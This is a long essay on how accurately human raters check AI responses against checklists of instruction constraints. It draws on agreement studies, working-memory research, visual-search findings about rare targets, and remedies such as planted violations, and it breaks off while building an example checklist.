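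If each criterion takes six minutes to check, a checklist with 19 criteria would take nearly two hours per response. A rater would save some of that time by reading the output once for all 19, but then she would have to remember more of it or keep going back to it.

### How well people agree on single constraints

Several other projects have asked people to judge constraints separately, usually to check that an LLM judge gives sensible answers. *TRACE BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots that play fictional characters, had seven people review 600 checklist items. The full checklists average 27 items, covering matters such as the character's background and manner of speaking. For each annotation, the person read the character's profile and the whole dialogue, then judged one item. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had two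 experts judge 250 responses, such as marketing emails and internal memos, to instructions with between 1 and 20 constraints. The experts saw the whole instruction but judged only one specified constraint per response.

The task in *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024) was closer to that of a rater with a real checklist. Two paid freelancers read stories and articles that averaged 4,000 words and judged about ten constraints on each, 321 in all. For each constraint, the freelancer highlighted the relevant passages and then marked the constraint as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

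| Study | What people judged | Criteria per text | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Research reports and coding trajectories | 1 at a time | 90.4%, kappa 0.81 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Role-play dialogues | 1 at a time | Fleiss' kappa 0.73 |
| Purpura and colleagues | Marketing and office texts | 1 at a time | 0.94, measure not named |
| Pham and colleagues | Stories and articles | about 10 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.0 and 0.2 |

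*Krippendorff's alpha can be read like kappa. The two values are for texts from two different models.*

The figure of 0.94 may be the second weakest, although it looks the most impressive. Purpura and colleagues had people check only the eight types of constraint that they had given to an LLM judge. According to that judge, models almost always satisfied six of the eight, including "avoid contradictions" and "clear purpose". If the eight types appeared equally often and the experts passed about as many responses as the judge did, they would have agreed 89 per cent of the time by chance. A raw agreement of 94 per cent would then mean a kappa of only about 0.5. By a similar calculation, the kappa of 0.73 in the role-play dialogues corresponds to a raw agreement of about 93 per cent. The two studies may therefore have had almost the same raw agreement, although agreement exceeded chance by considerably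 more in the role-play study.

Only the freelancers' study, out of the four, gave people a list to work through, and their agreement was at or barely above chance. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the length of the texts, which they say made the narrative hard to follow. Length can't be the whole explanation, because people agreed well on the longer research reports in Peng and colleagues' study. The freelancers spent 20 to 25 minutes on each text. Reading 4,000 words at an ordinary pace takes about 16 minutes, so they had less than a minute per constraint to find the relevant passages and decide whether the constraint was met.

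The difference can't safely be attributed to having ten constraints instead of one, though. The freelancers chose among three answers, and many of their disagreements were about whether a constraint was fully or only partially satisfied. For one model's texts, 60 per cent of disagreements were of this kind, and only 6 per cent were the more serious kind, between "satisfied" and "not satisfied". For the other model's texts, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent. The annotators also said that wordy texts made it hard to tell whether some constraints had been met. Constraints on a story are often open to interpretation, and nobody had screened these for ambiguity, as Peng and colleagues did with theirs.

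Wording matters even when instructions ask for very simple operations. In *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), models had to answer a multiple-choice question and then change the answer, for instance by printing it backwards or adding one to it. The researchers carried out every instruction by hand and rewrote it until they all produced the same output. They had to specify details such as what to leave out of the answer and how to present it. The benchmark tests how well models follow instructions, not how well people check them, but raters face the same ambiguity. If two people would carry out an instruction differently, they may well disagree about whether a model has followed it.

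The other three studies found high agreement, which suggests that people can often reach the same answer about a clear criterion when they have nothing else to check. This isn't evidence of how well people do with a long checklist, because an annotator who receives one criterion can't skip the next one, confuse it with a similar one or assume that a response that has passed twelve checks will pass the thirteenth. If long lists cause such errors, they wouldn't appear in a study of single criteria, even if the criteria came from long checklists, as they did for the role-play dialogues.

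### The experiment that is missing

The comparison of short and long lists outlined earlier would be more convincing if the right answers didn't come from other people. Nobody seems to have scored human raters on constraints that a program can verify, although the material for doing so largely exists. Purpura and colleagues use code to check 13 of their 21 types of constraint, such as sentence length and forbidden keywords, but they left those types out of their human study because they only wanted to validate the LLM judge.

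An experimenter could take 120 responses to instructions with 20 constraints and choose five constraints for each response, one of which the response violates. Both a program and a person would need to be able to check all five, which rules out a target readability score because people don't compute one by eye. The program would also have to count a constraint as satisfied only when it is fully met. Purpura and colleagues' code gives partial credit between 0 and 1 and counts any score of 0.5 or more as satisfied, so a rater who found a real violation could be marked wrong.

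One rater would then check the five constraints alone. A second would check them mixed in random order with five others, and a third with fifteen others. All three would read the same response. Only their answers on the five shared constraints would count, so the added constraints would need no gold label and could be of any type. If 36 raters each judged 30 different responses, ten at each list length, every response would get three raters per length. That would give 360 judgments of violated constraints at each length, somewhat more than the 290 calculated earlier. These judgments wouldn't be fully independent, because several raters would judge the same violation. But the same violations would appear at every length, so a difference between lengths couldn't come from some violations being harder to spot.

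The experimenter would have to decide how many of the added constraints the response violates. If the share of violated constraints stays the same, the long list contains more violations. If the number stays the same, violations become rarer. Either change might affect how people search, so the experiment would need two versions of the long list, one with the same share of violations as the short list and one with the same number.

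The experiment should also compare two ways of paying raters. One group would earn an hourly wage, and so have no financial reason to rush through a long list. The other could receive a fixed fee per task, like the workers on Mechanical Turk. If accuracy fell only in the second group, the remedy would be to pay for the additional checks rather than shorten the lists. To separate reading time from checking time, the software should show the response before the list and record how long the rater spends on each question. Because the order is random, the experimenter could also see how errors vary with position in the list. If they become more common towards the end, raters are probably tiring. If they are more common than in shorter lists from the first question onwards, raters may be hurrying because they can see how much is left.

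These experiments would be worth repeating with long agent trajectories. In a similar test of LLM judges by Peng and colleagues, every model did worse on coding trajectories when it had to judge four or five criteria in a single call, while the changes on research reports were small and mixed. People may likewise be able to check a short text against many criteria, or a long text against one criterion, but struggle to check a long text against many. An experiment that used only short responses would not detect this.

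The version with short responses would require 12,600 checks. At half a minute each, they would take 105 hours of rating, about a fifth of the time Peng and colleagues spent on their labels.

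## How many requirements can a person hold in mind while checking?

If long lists make raters less accurate, one obvious explanation is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Psychologists have studied this limit for seventy years, but apparently never in people checking AI responses. Their subjects repeated digits, interpreted graphs and searched pictures, so applying the results to human raters means inferring from a different task.

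### Seven items, or perhaps four

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while using it. The most famous estimate of its size comes from Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. In one experiment he reviewed, people heard a list at one item per second and then repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits, but only about five one-syllable English words. A word carries far more information than a binary digit, so Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks, or familiar units, and hardly depends on how much information each chunk contains. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised renaming groups of binary digits as single numbers until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Miller suspected that the recurrence of the number seven in different experiments was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

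In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) put the limit lower, at three to five chunks. He argued that people can often repeat more items than that because they rehearse or group them. For example, someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the twelve letters FBICBSIBMIRS needs to remember only four chunks. Some researchers doubt that there is a fixed limit, and Cowan discusses seven competing views.

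The number of constraints a rater can hold in mind depends on how the rater groups them into chunks, which rules out a simple rule such as "no more than four constraints per rater". The instruction "write it as a press release" implies a headline, a date and a contact address. A former journalist may remember these as one chunk, while another rater may have to remember each separately.

People also mix up items more often as lists get longer. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of varying length and tested them on a randomly chosen word from each. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely one that hadn't been on it. They remembered the words but lost track of which was which. A rater could similarly remember two word limits, 150 for the introduction and 50 for the summary,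 but swap them.

### Items that have to be considered together

How many items there are may matter less than how many the person has to consider together. Sweller (1994), in *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design*, called this element interactivity. Elements interact if a person can't make sense of one without the others. A student of a foreign language can learn each noun separately, so even a very long vocabulary list requires only one pair of words in mind at a time. Learning to turn a/b = c into a = cb is different. Sweller counts five elements:

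1. Multiply the left side by b, which gives ab/b.
2. Do the same to the right side, which gives cb.
3. Write the new equation, ab/b = cb.
4. Cancel the b's on the left.
5. Write the result, a = cb.

Each step is easy, but none is much use without the others, so the student has to hold all five in mind at once. The long vocabulary list may take weeks to learn and still put less load on working memory at any one moment.

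Sweller's theory is about learning, and he didn't study people who check texts. If it applies to them, the load on a rater depends on the largest group of constraints she must consider together, and a checklist of 30 unrelated items could be a lighter load than one of four related items. Nobody could calculate this load from the instruction alone, because what counts as one element depends on the person. For example, most adults who remember their algebra treat all five steps as one. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* also says that interacting elements are easy to count, but that researchers can only estimate what a learner already knows, from tests or a teacher's judgment.

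The best-known attempt to find the limit for interacting items is *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues. They needed a task that people couldn't split into smaller parts, so they chose statistical interactions. Suppose a plant grows faster in sun than in shade. If fertiliser increases the advantage of sun, that is a two-way interaction between sun and fertiliser. If fertiliser does this in clay but not in sand, the interaction is three-way. If the difference between clay and sand also depends on the season, it is four-way. With two values for each variable, a four-way interaction has 16 combinations to compare and a five-way has 32.

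*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a summary on the news site phys.org, describes an experiment in which 30 academics completed sentences to match sets of graphs. The participants were used to interpreting this sort of data. Each problem involved two to five variables, all fictitious so that nobody could use prior knowledge to group them. The researchers timed each answer and asked how confident the participant was.

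Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. Participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence fell too, so they had some idea that they were failing, and one said, "I kept losing information."

This experiment matters for raters because the participants didn't just take longer but made more errors, even with the information in front of them. The problems came with bar graphs, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). One participant reported, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back," but being able to go back apparently wasn't enough to prevent the errors.

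Few instructions contain anything like a four-way interaction, however, and reading bars is very different from reading prose. *What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* used a verbal task, in which people drew conclusions from statements such as "Henry is more organized and less helpful than Brian". They were less accurate with three statements than with two, and when each statement compared people on two qualities instead of one. Adding the third statement also lowered accuracy more when there were two qualities, but response times showed no such extra effect. For single sentences, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (2010), in *Relational knowledge*, report that the number of things a reader has to relate predicts difficulty about as well as measures designed for language do.

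The general limit is estimated at one relation among four things at a time. People work around this by splitting a problem into steps or by treating several things as one chunk, but chunking makes some of the relations inside the chunk inaccessible. A rater who remembers a group of conditions as "the formal version" may have to recall the separate conditions to see whether the greeting depends on the recipient's rank.

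### Looking for several things at once

A rater can read a response once for each constraint, or read it once and check all the constraints together. With 20 constraints and a 1,000-word response, the first method would take about 80 minutes at an ordinary reading pace, so most raters will check several constraints at once at least some of the time. The freelancers in Pham and colleagues' study had time for only one full reading.

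Judging several attributes together reduces accuracy on each, at least with simple sounds. In an experiment that Miller describes, listeners could tell apart about six pitches or about five levels of loudness. If judging both together had not reduced their accuracy, they would have distinguished about 28 combinations, but they distinguished only about nine. In another experiment, people saw a display for a moment and then reported one of its three attributes. They were more accurate when they knew in advance which one to report. Miller attributes this to the others having to judge all three. A rater's accuracy on each constraint may similarly fall as the list grows, although a rater can reread the response, and the people in these experiments could not check the sounds or displays again.

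Research on visual search has found a similar loss of efficiency when people look for two things at once. Menneer and colleagues had people search X-ray images for two categories of object, either together or in separate searches. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites the result as an example of the multiple-target cost, the loss of efficiency from looking for more things. In *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search* (2014), Barrett and Zobay measured this effect with targets that differed from other items in their tilt. People were slower and less accurate when they looked for two targets, and the delay was much the same however many items were on the screen. They were less accurate than two independent searches would be, but more accurate than expected if they could look for only one target at a time.

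The difficulty of checking several requirements may arise after a person has found the right place to look. *Concurrent evaluation of independently cued features during perceptual decisions and saccadic targeting* raises the possibility that people can apply only a limited number of decision criteria to an item once they have selected it. If that also holds for text, a rater might find the offending sentence and judge its tone but not its length. Highlighting the sentence would then do little to help.

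Other search experiments make long lists look surprisingly manageable. In hybrid search, people first memorise a set of targets and then look for any of them in a picture. Wolfe's participants memorised 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 photographed objects and searched displays of 1 to 16 items, as *Examining the effects of passive and active strategies on behavior* recounts. Response time rose in a straight line with the number of items on display, but only with the logarithm of the number of targets. For a display of a given size,

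time = a + b × log₂(M)

where M is the number of memorised targets, a is the time with one target and b is the time that each doubling adds. Going from 1 target to 16 adds 4b, and going from 16 to 100 adds only another 2.6b. Wolfe used the pattern to predict response times for 100 targets, and the prediction held. Later work found it for categories of objects too. Sixteen targets are far more than working memory holds, so these people must have kept most of them in long-term memory.

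The formula describes how long a search takes and doesn't cover errors. It applies most naturally to something like a list of 100 banned words that a rater knows by heart. Most checklists are different. Wolfe's participants had to say whether any target was there, while a rater has to give a separate answer for every constraint. A photographed object also has a definite appearance, which a missing summary does not. And a rater gets a new list with each instruction. According to *Investigating the effects of context, visual working memory, and inhibitory control*, people search fastest and most accurately when the targets stay the same throughout, worse when the targets are new on every trial, and worst when old targets become things to ignore. A rater faces that last situation if one instruction forbids bullet points and the next requires them.

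### Why not just look at the list again?

In most of the memory experiments, people could not look back at the list. A rater usually has her list of constraints on screen, so she can read one, check it, record her answer and forget it. Miller describes making separate judgments one after another as one of the main ways around the limits he found. Cowan excludes experiments in which the material stays visible during recall, because people can then empty their working memory and refill it. His limit of about four therefore applies to what a person can hold between two looks at the list. On this view, memory limits should make a rater slower on long lists but not less accurate.

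The objection seems right to me in principle when the constraints are unrelated, like items on a shopping list, but it assumes that the rater has time to look again.

 

A rater with ten minutes per task may have to rely on memory instead of rereading the requirements, which saves time but leads to errors. Rereading also helps only if she notices that she needs to do it. If she has swapped two word limits in memory, as Oberauer's participants swapped words, she still has a limit in mind and may see no reason to check it.

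Conditional rules cause a different problem. Take the rule "If the reply mentions a price, it must name the currency." A reply that mentions no price satisfies this rule, whether or not it names a currency. But according to Halford, Wilson and Phillips, people who read a conditional at first picture only the case in which both parts are true, such as a reply with a price and a currency. They have to work out the other permitted cases from what they know. A rater who stops at the first case might wrongly fail a reply that mentions no price, and rereading the rule may only bring the same case to mind. How serious this is probably depends on the wording and the subject, since people picture more of the cases when a conditional is a promise.

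Counts across a whole text are difficult because the rater has to remember the running total, which isn't on the list. Cowan discusses a task in which people compare each item in a series with the one that came, say, three places earlier. This is hard even with only three items involved, because people must keep updating what they remember. A rater who counted positive reviews, customer numbers and uses of a banned word in one reading would be doing something similar. Unlike the items in the series, the text stays available, so she can count one thing per reading or keep a tally on paper. Either should remove most of the difficulty.

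In the University of Queensland's account, Halford warns that when a task exceeds what people can process, they may switch to a simpler version that leaves something out. He was talking about jobs such as coordinating firefighters, and his warning was not a result of the experiment. A rater might similarly check a rule without its exception. She would then think she had checked the full constraint, and her answer would not show the omission.

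### Ten format rules and three rules about a meeting

Suppose a user wants a notice about a company meeting and gives ten format rules. The notice needs a title, the date on the first line, three paragraphs, British spelling, the company's full name, one link and a contact address at the end. It must not contain bold type, bullet points or exclamation marks. A rater can check these rules in any order and needs to keep only one in mind at a time. If she overlooks an American spelling, she can still judge the other nine rules correctly.

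Another user supplies the record of the meeting and asks for a summary, with only three rules:

1. Use at most 100 words, not counting quotations.
2. If more than two people voted against the decision, use up to 150 words instead.
3. Quote everyone who voted against it, and paraphrase everyone else.

The summary has 128 words, including quotations of eight words each from Ana, Ben and Chloe. The record shows that Ana and Ben voted against the decision. Chloe criticised it but voted in favour.

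The summary breaks the third rule by quoting Chloe instead of paraphrasing her. Only two people voted against, so the limit is 100 words, and the summary has 104 outside the quotations, or 112 if Chloe's wrongly quoted words count. It's unclear from the rules which count is right, but both are over the limit. A rater who sees three quotations and assumes three opponents will miss both errors, because she will accept Chloe's quotation and apply the limit of 150 words. Rereading the rules won't help her, because she already remembers them. She would have to check the record of the votes.

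She could also make a mistake by treating the rules as independent. If Chloe had voted against the decision, a rater who checked only the first rule would have marked a summary as failing even though it was within its limit.

Anyone can keep track of the meeting rules if she checks them in the right order and writes down who voted against, which limit applies and how many words count. The main difficulty is seeing that she has to check the votes first, because the rules mention length first. The ten format rules aren't necessarily easier overall. At the 2 per cent error rate used earlier, a rater would make at least one mistake on them 18 per cent of the time, so the meeting rules are harder only if she gets something wrong on them more than 18 per cent of the time.

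The experiment proposed in the previous section could test whether rereading the list of constraints makes up for limited memory. Some raters would keep the list on screen, and others would have to put it away before reading the response. Both groups would check independent and dependent constraints. If rereading does make up for limited memory, raters who keep the list should take longer as independent constraints are added but lose little accuracy per constraint. They should still make more errors as dependent constraints are added.

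## Why do checkers miss rare violations and second violations?

A rater can know every constraint on her list, read the sentence that breaks one, and still miss the violation. Vision researchers have studied this kind of miss for decades because radiologists and airport screeners overlook tumours and weapons that are visible in their images. Like most of the memory research, these experiments did not involve AI responses, and nearly all used pictures.

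### When there is seldom anything to find

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search displays that somewhat resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among up to 17 toys, birds, clothes and other objects. Each display stayed on screen until they answered.

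The misses alone don't show whether rarity makes people worse at seeing tools or less willing to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of targets found, and z converts a rate into standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means a better ability to tell targets from other things, and a higher c means more reluctance to report a target. Applied to the average rates of Fleck and Mitroff's participants, the formulas give:

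| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

*These are the ten participants who could not correct their answers.*

As tools became rarer, people missed three times as many but raised fewer false alarms, and d′ didn't change. By this measure, they had become more reluctant to report a tool but were no less able to detect one. The d′ values match less exactly than they appear to, because the last false-alarm rate is based on about six errors.

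The other ten participants could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key. They missed 4, 10 and 10 per cent of the tools after corrections, compared with 8, 19 and 27 per cent before. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often noticed the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly. They also conclude that rarity doesn't matter when people can correct themselves, but ten people who each saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition are too few to establish this. The rise from 4 to 10 per cent may well be real. Such slips should matter less for a rater, who has longer than the participants' average of under three seconds and can usually change a tick before she submits.

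The shift in willingness also appears when studies are pooled. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people more reluctant to report a target by 1.8 standard deviations (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but had no reliable effect on d′, their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

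The best evidence on professionals at work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to only about 1 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

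False alarms were somewhat rarer in the clinic, at 20 per cent compared with 27 per cent in the laboratory, but this difference could be due to chance. The rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may have been less able to detect cancers at work as well as more reluctant to report them. With only 50 cancers, that difference could also be due to chance. In the laboratory, the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful there.

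Rarity also matters for each kind of target. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people who look for two kinds at once miss more of the rarer kind. Tiredness or haste would affect both kinds. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A rater may therefore keep watching for wrong word counts, which are common in model responses, but miss a sentence in the wrong language because she hasn't seen one for weeks.

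### Better models and more reluctant raters

The remedy depends on whether a rater has become more reluctant to flag violations or less able to detect them. The invented rater from earlier catches 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 3 per cent of satisfied constraints, which gives her a d′ of 2.7. Suppose she starts checking a better model's responses, where violations are rarer, and catches only 65 per cent of them. If she has only become more reluctant, her false alarm rate will have fallen to about 1 per cent, and encouraging her to flag more would restore both of her old rates. If her false alarm rate is still 3 per cent, she has lost ability, and encouragement would get her back to catching 80 per cent only if she also flagged nearly 8 per cent of satisfied constraints. A rest, more time or an easier task would help her more.

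Some reluctance to report violations is sensible. If 1 per cent of constraints are violated, a rater who has become reluctant makes about 130 errors in 10,000 judgments, compared with about 320 before. Her average score is also closer to the truth. The model satisfies 99 per cent of its constraints, and she reports 98.4 per cent, where before she would have reported 96.2 per cent. But she finds fewer of the violations, which is a problem for a developer who wants to know what the model still gets wrong.

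A developer therefore can't assume that a rater's accuracy on a test full of violations will hold in her daily work. The radiologists caught 88 per cent of the cancers in such a test and 70 per cent in the clinic. A correction like the one Lee, Zeng and colleagues propose for average scores would be wrong if it used rates from such a test.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making checkers too strict. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories with no sharp boundary. When one category became rare, people began to include more borderline items in it if they weren't told whether their answers were right, and fewer if they were. A rater who checks replies for politeness and rarely sees a rude one any more might start to fail replies that are merely brisk. As models improve, raters could therefore raise more false alarms on vague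 criteria, even while they miss more of the violations they have to search for.

### After the first failure

Radiologists have known for over fifty years that finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss another in the same image. They call this "satisfaction of search". *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) explains that psychologists prefer the second term. They have found the same effect in laboratory searches for letters. In an experiment described in Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*, second items were 14 per cent harder to notice than the same items alone. People missed the second item 6 per cent of the time when it was identical to the first, and nearly 20 per cent of the time when it was different.

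The old name, "satisfaction of search", implies that people stop looking once they have found something. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* says that work by Berbaum and colleagues showed that this explanation is wrong. But Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, report evidence of early stopping. They hid semi-transparent happy and angry faces in photographs of dense natural scenes. Some scenes had one conspicuous face, some one faint face, and some both, so the researchers could test whether a conspicuous face made people miss the faint one. Whether people stop early may depend on the task.

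A different second item is much harder to find than an identical one, which early stopping can't easily explain. People may also keep searching for more of what they have just found. Either way, they aren't simply unwilling to report something they have seen. People who stop early need a reason to continue, and those who keep looking for the same thing need a reminder of what else could be wrong. *Why we still miss breast cancers* advises radiologists to survey the whole image systematically before they concentrate on the main finding, which might help with both problems.

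Unlike a radiologist, a rater has a reason to stop at the first violation when a response must meet every constraint to pass, because that violation settles the verdict. But if the developer uses the share of constraints met, stopping early can inflate the score. If a response violates three of its 20 constraints, and the rater finds one and ticks the rest without looking, she reports 95 per cent instead of 85. These errors always favour bad responses, because they only raise the scores of responses with at least two violations.

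A checklist should make raters less likely to miss a second violation, because they know what to look for next, whereas a radiologist doesn't know how many abnormalities to expect. The risk seems greater when raters judge the response as a whole. For example, a rater who has found a spelling mistake may find three more and never notice that the dates are wrong.

### Long sessions

Detection can also decline over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In an experiment Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported its rare double steps. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. We can't tell from the number of misses alone whether they noticed fewer double steps or became less willing to report them. Later research has found evidence of both, depending on the task.

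A rater whose attention lapses can reread the paragraph, whereas someone who missed a double step could not see it again. Fleck and Mitroff's participants could also look at each display for as long as they liked, and they showed little sign of decline. Half of them began their 80-minute session with the 1,000 displays in which tools were rarest, and half ended with them, but the order made no systematic difference. This is weak evidence, because there were 20 participants and they could rest after every 200 displays.

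Lapses of attention may still explain many misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for some people and 50 per cent for others. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses among people who rarely saw a T. On this account, many misses are real failures to detect the target, so raters would need breaks or more varied work rather than encouragement to flag more.

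There are two reasons to doubt that mind wandering explains the misses. First, people reported their thoughts after they had answered, and someone who realises she has just missed a T may infer that she wasn't concentrating. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback to prevent this, but Fleck and Mitroff's participants slowed down after a miss without being told about it, so people sometimes know they have missed one. Second, mind wandering made people slower to answer "absent", while rarity made them faster, so something else must have caused the faster answers.

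### Inspectors and proofreaders

Industrial inspection is closer to rating than laboratory search is, because the inspector checks one object for several kinds of defect. Aust, Mitrovic and Pons (2021), in *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection of Aircraft Engine Blades*, showed 50 people who worked in engine maintenance photographs of 12 jet engine blades, each before and after cleaning. The participants judged 86.8 per cent of the clean blades correctly but only 66.8 per cent of the dirty ones. Eight of the 12 blades were defective, so calling every blade defective would have been right 67 per cent of the time. Professional inspectors searched more systematically than engineers and assembly workers did, but expertise had no significant effect on accuracy. Padding may hinder raters as dirt hindered these participants, since the annotators in Pham and colleagues'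 study complained that wordy texts made constraints hard to judge.

Such accuracy is fairly typical. Aust and colleagues list results from other studies, including 52 per cent for highway bridges, 67 per cent for piston rings and, from research by See, 75 per cent for new, clean precision parts of nuclear weapons.

People can do much better on an easy task. Jambon, Forat and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, had three trained technicians look for glass, fibres and bits of stopper in 16 vials of water. The technicians followed a fixed procedure that included viewing the vials for five seconds in front of a white and a black background, and they made no errors in 96 inspections. Ten of the 16 vials were defective. Neither experiment shows how inspectors perform when defects are rare.

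Proofreading is even more similar to checking a response, because proofreaders also search prose, and authors know they can read past an obvious typo several times. But a typo is visible in the word or phrase around it, while many constraints, such as a length limit or a required summary, apply to the whole response. Raters can't miss violations of those constraints just by overlooking one spot. The picture experiments and proofreading therefore seem most relevant to constraints that one word or sentence can break.

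### Planted violations and other remedies

Many attempts to make people find rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Researchers have shown people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet, filmed them as they searched, split the display in two, and made them wait before they answered. None of this removed the effect of rarity, although filming improved detection overall. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one worked. It was to insert bursts of displays with frequent targets and tell people after each answer whether they were right, which also increased false alarms.

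A period when targets are common can improve detection even after it ends. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners checked five sets of bags. Weapons were common only in the fourth set. The screeners found a larger share of the weapons in that set and continued to do better in the fifth.

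Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets work when they are scattered through the task. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10 per cent of 250 displays. Some also saw 50 extra displays scattered among these, each with a T that was circled in red after they answered. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays with the extra displays than without them. Showing a burst of extra displays halfway through worked about as well.

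The main limitation appeared in the second experiment, where people searched for a T or an O. When all the planted targets were one letter, people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Planting targets led people to look first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but not to inspect more of the display. A developer who plants only responses that are too long should therefore expect raters to get better at noticing excessive length, and perhaps nothing else. The developer would need to plant examples of every kind of violation that matters, including the implicit ones.

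Becker and colleagues think planting improves people's ability to find targets, and doesn't just make people more willing to report them, because false alarms didn't increase. The evidence for this is weak. In their fourth experiment, planting raised the share of targets found from 69 to 74 per cent. If the false alarm rate was 1 per cent without planting, greater willingness alone would explain that gain while raising false alarms to only about 1.5 per cent. The experiment could easily have missed such a small increase.

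Planting worked even without the red circle, though people did better overall with it. But telling raters after every ordinary answer whether they were right might make them miss more violations. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the shift towards "absent" was about one standard deviation larger with feedback on every display than with no feedback, probably because such feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Feedback on the planted items is safer because it reminds people that targets exist.

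Many countries already require airports to use software that projects a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener when she has spotted it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than those without it, although the airports may have differed in other ways. Planted items can also measure how many violations raters catch, as they did for the radiologists. But the same set of planted violations can't both improve detection and measure it well, because measurement requires them to be rare, whereas Becker and colleagues planted enough to raise the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 per cent.

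Another approach is to ask raters a question they can't answer with "nothing here". Becker and colleagues describe a study in which Taylor and colleagues asked people which item in a display most resembled the target, and the effect of rarity disappeared. When other researchers then asked whether that item was the target, the effect returned. Raters could similarly be asked to name the constraint that a response comes closest to violating. They would have to look, but they would still have to decide whether the response violated that constraint, and they might be as reluctant as before to say it did.

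Paying checkers a bonus for each confirmed violation may help a little, though it could also encourage false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but rarity still influenced them more than reward did.

He could also hire a second rater. The results of double reading are mixed, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that detection was no better with inserted known cases than with two people screening every image. A second rater doubles the cost of checking, while planting known cases at the rate Becker and colleagues used in their first experiment raises it by a fifth.

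## How is a long instruction turned into a checklist?

The checklist determines much of what raters can find, and neither planted violations nor a second rater will help if a constraint is missing from it. Most published advice on writing checklists comes from projects that used LLM judges. It should suit human raters too, but nobody seems to have tested a full procedure with them.

### Nine demands in one paragraph

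Suppose the manager of a block of flats gives an AI system this instruction, invented for illustration:

> Write an email to the residents of Elm Court. The water will be off on Tuesday 11 May from 9 am to noon while a plumber replaces the pump. Give the date, times and reason in the first paragraph. Then list three things to do beforehand, as bullet points of at most 12 words each. Keep the email under 150 words, polite and free of jargon, and don't mention the cost. If you include the caretaker's number, 555 0142, say that he only answers it on weekdays.

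The writer of the checklist starts by listing the demands in the order they appear:

1. an email to the residents of Elm Court
2. the date, times and reason in the first paragraph
3. three things to do beforehand
4. bullet points
5. at most 12 words per bullet
6. under 150 words in all
7. polite and free of jargon
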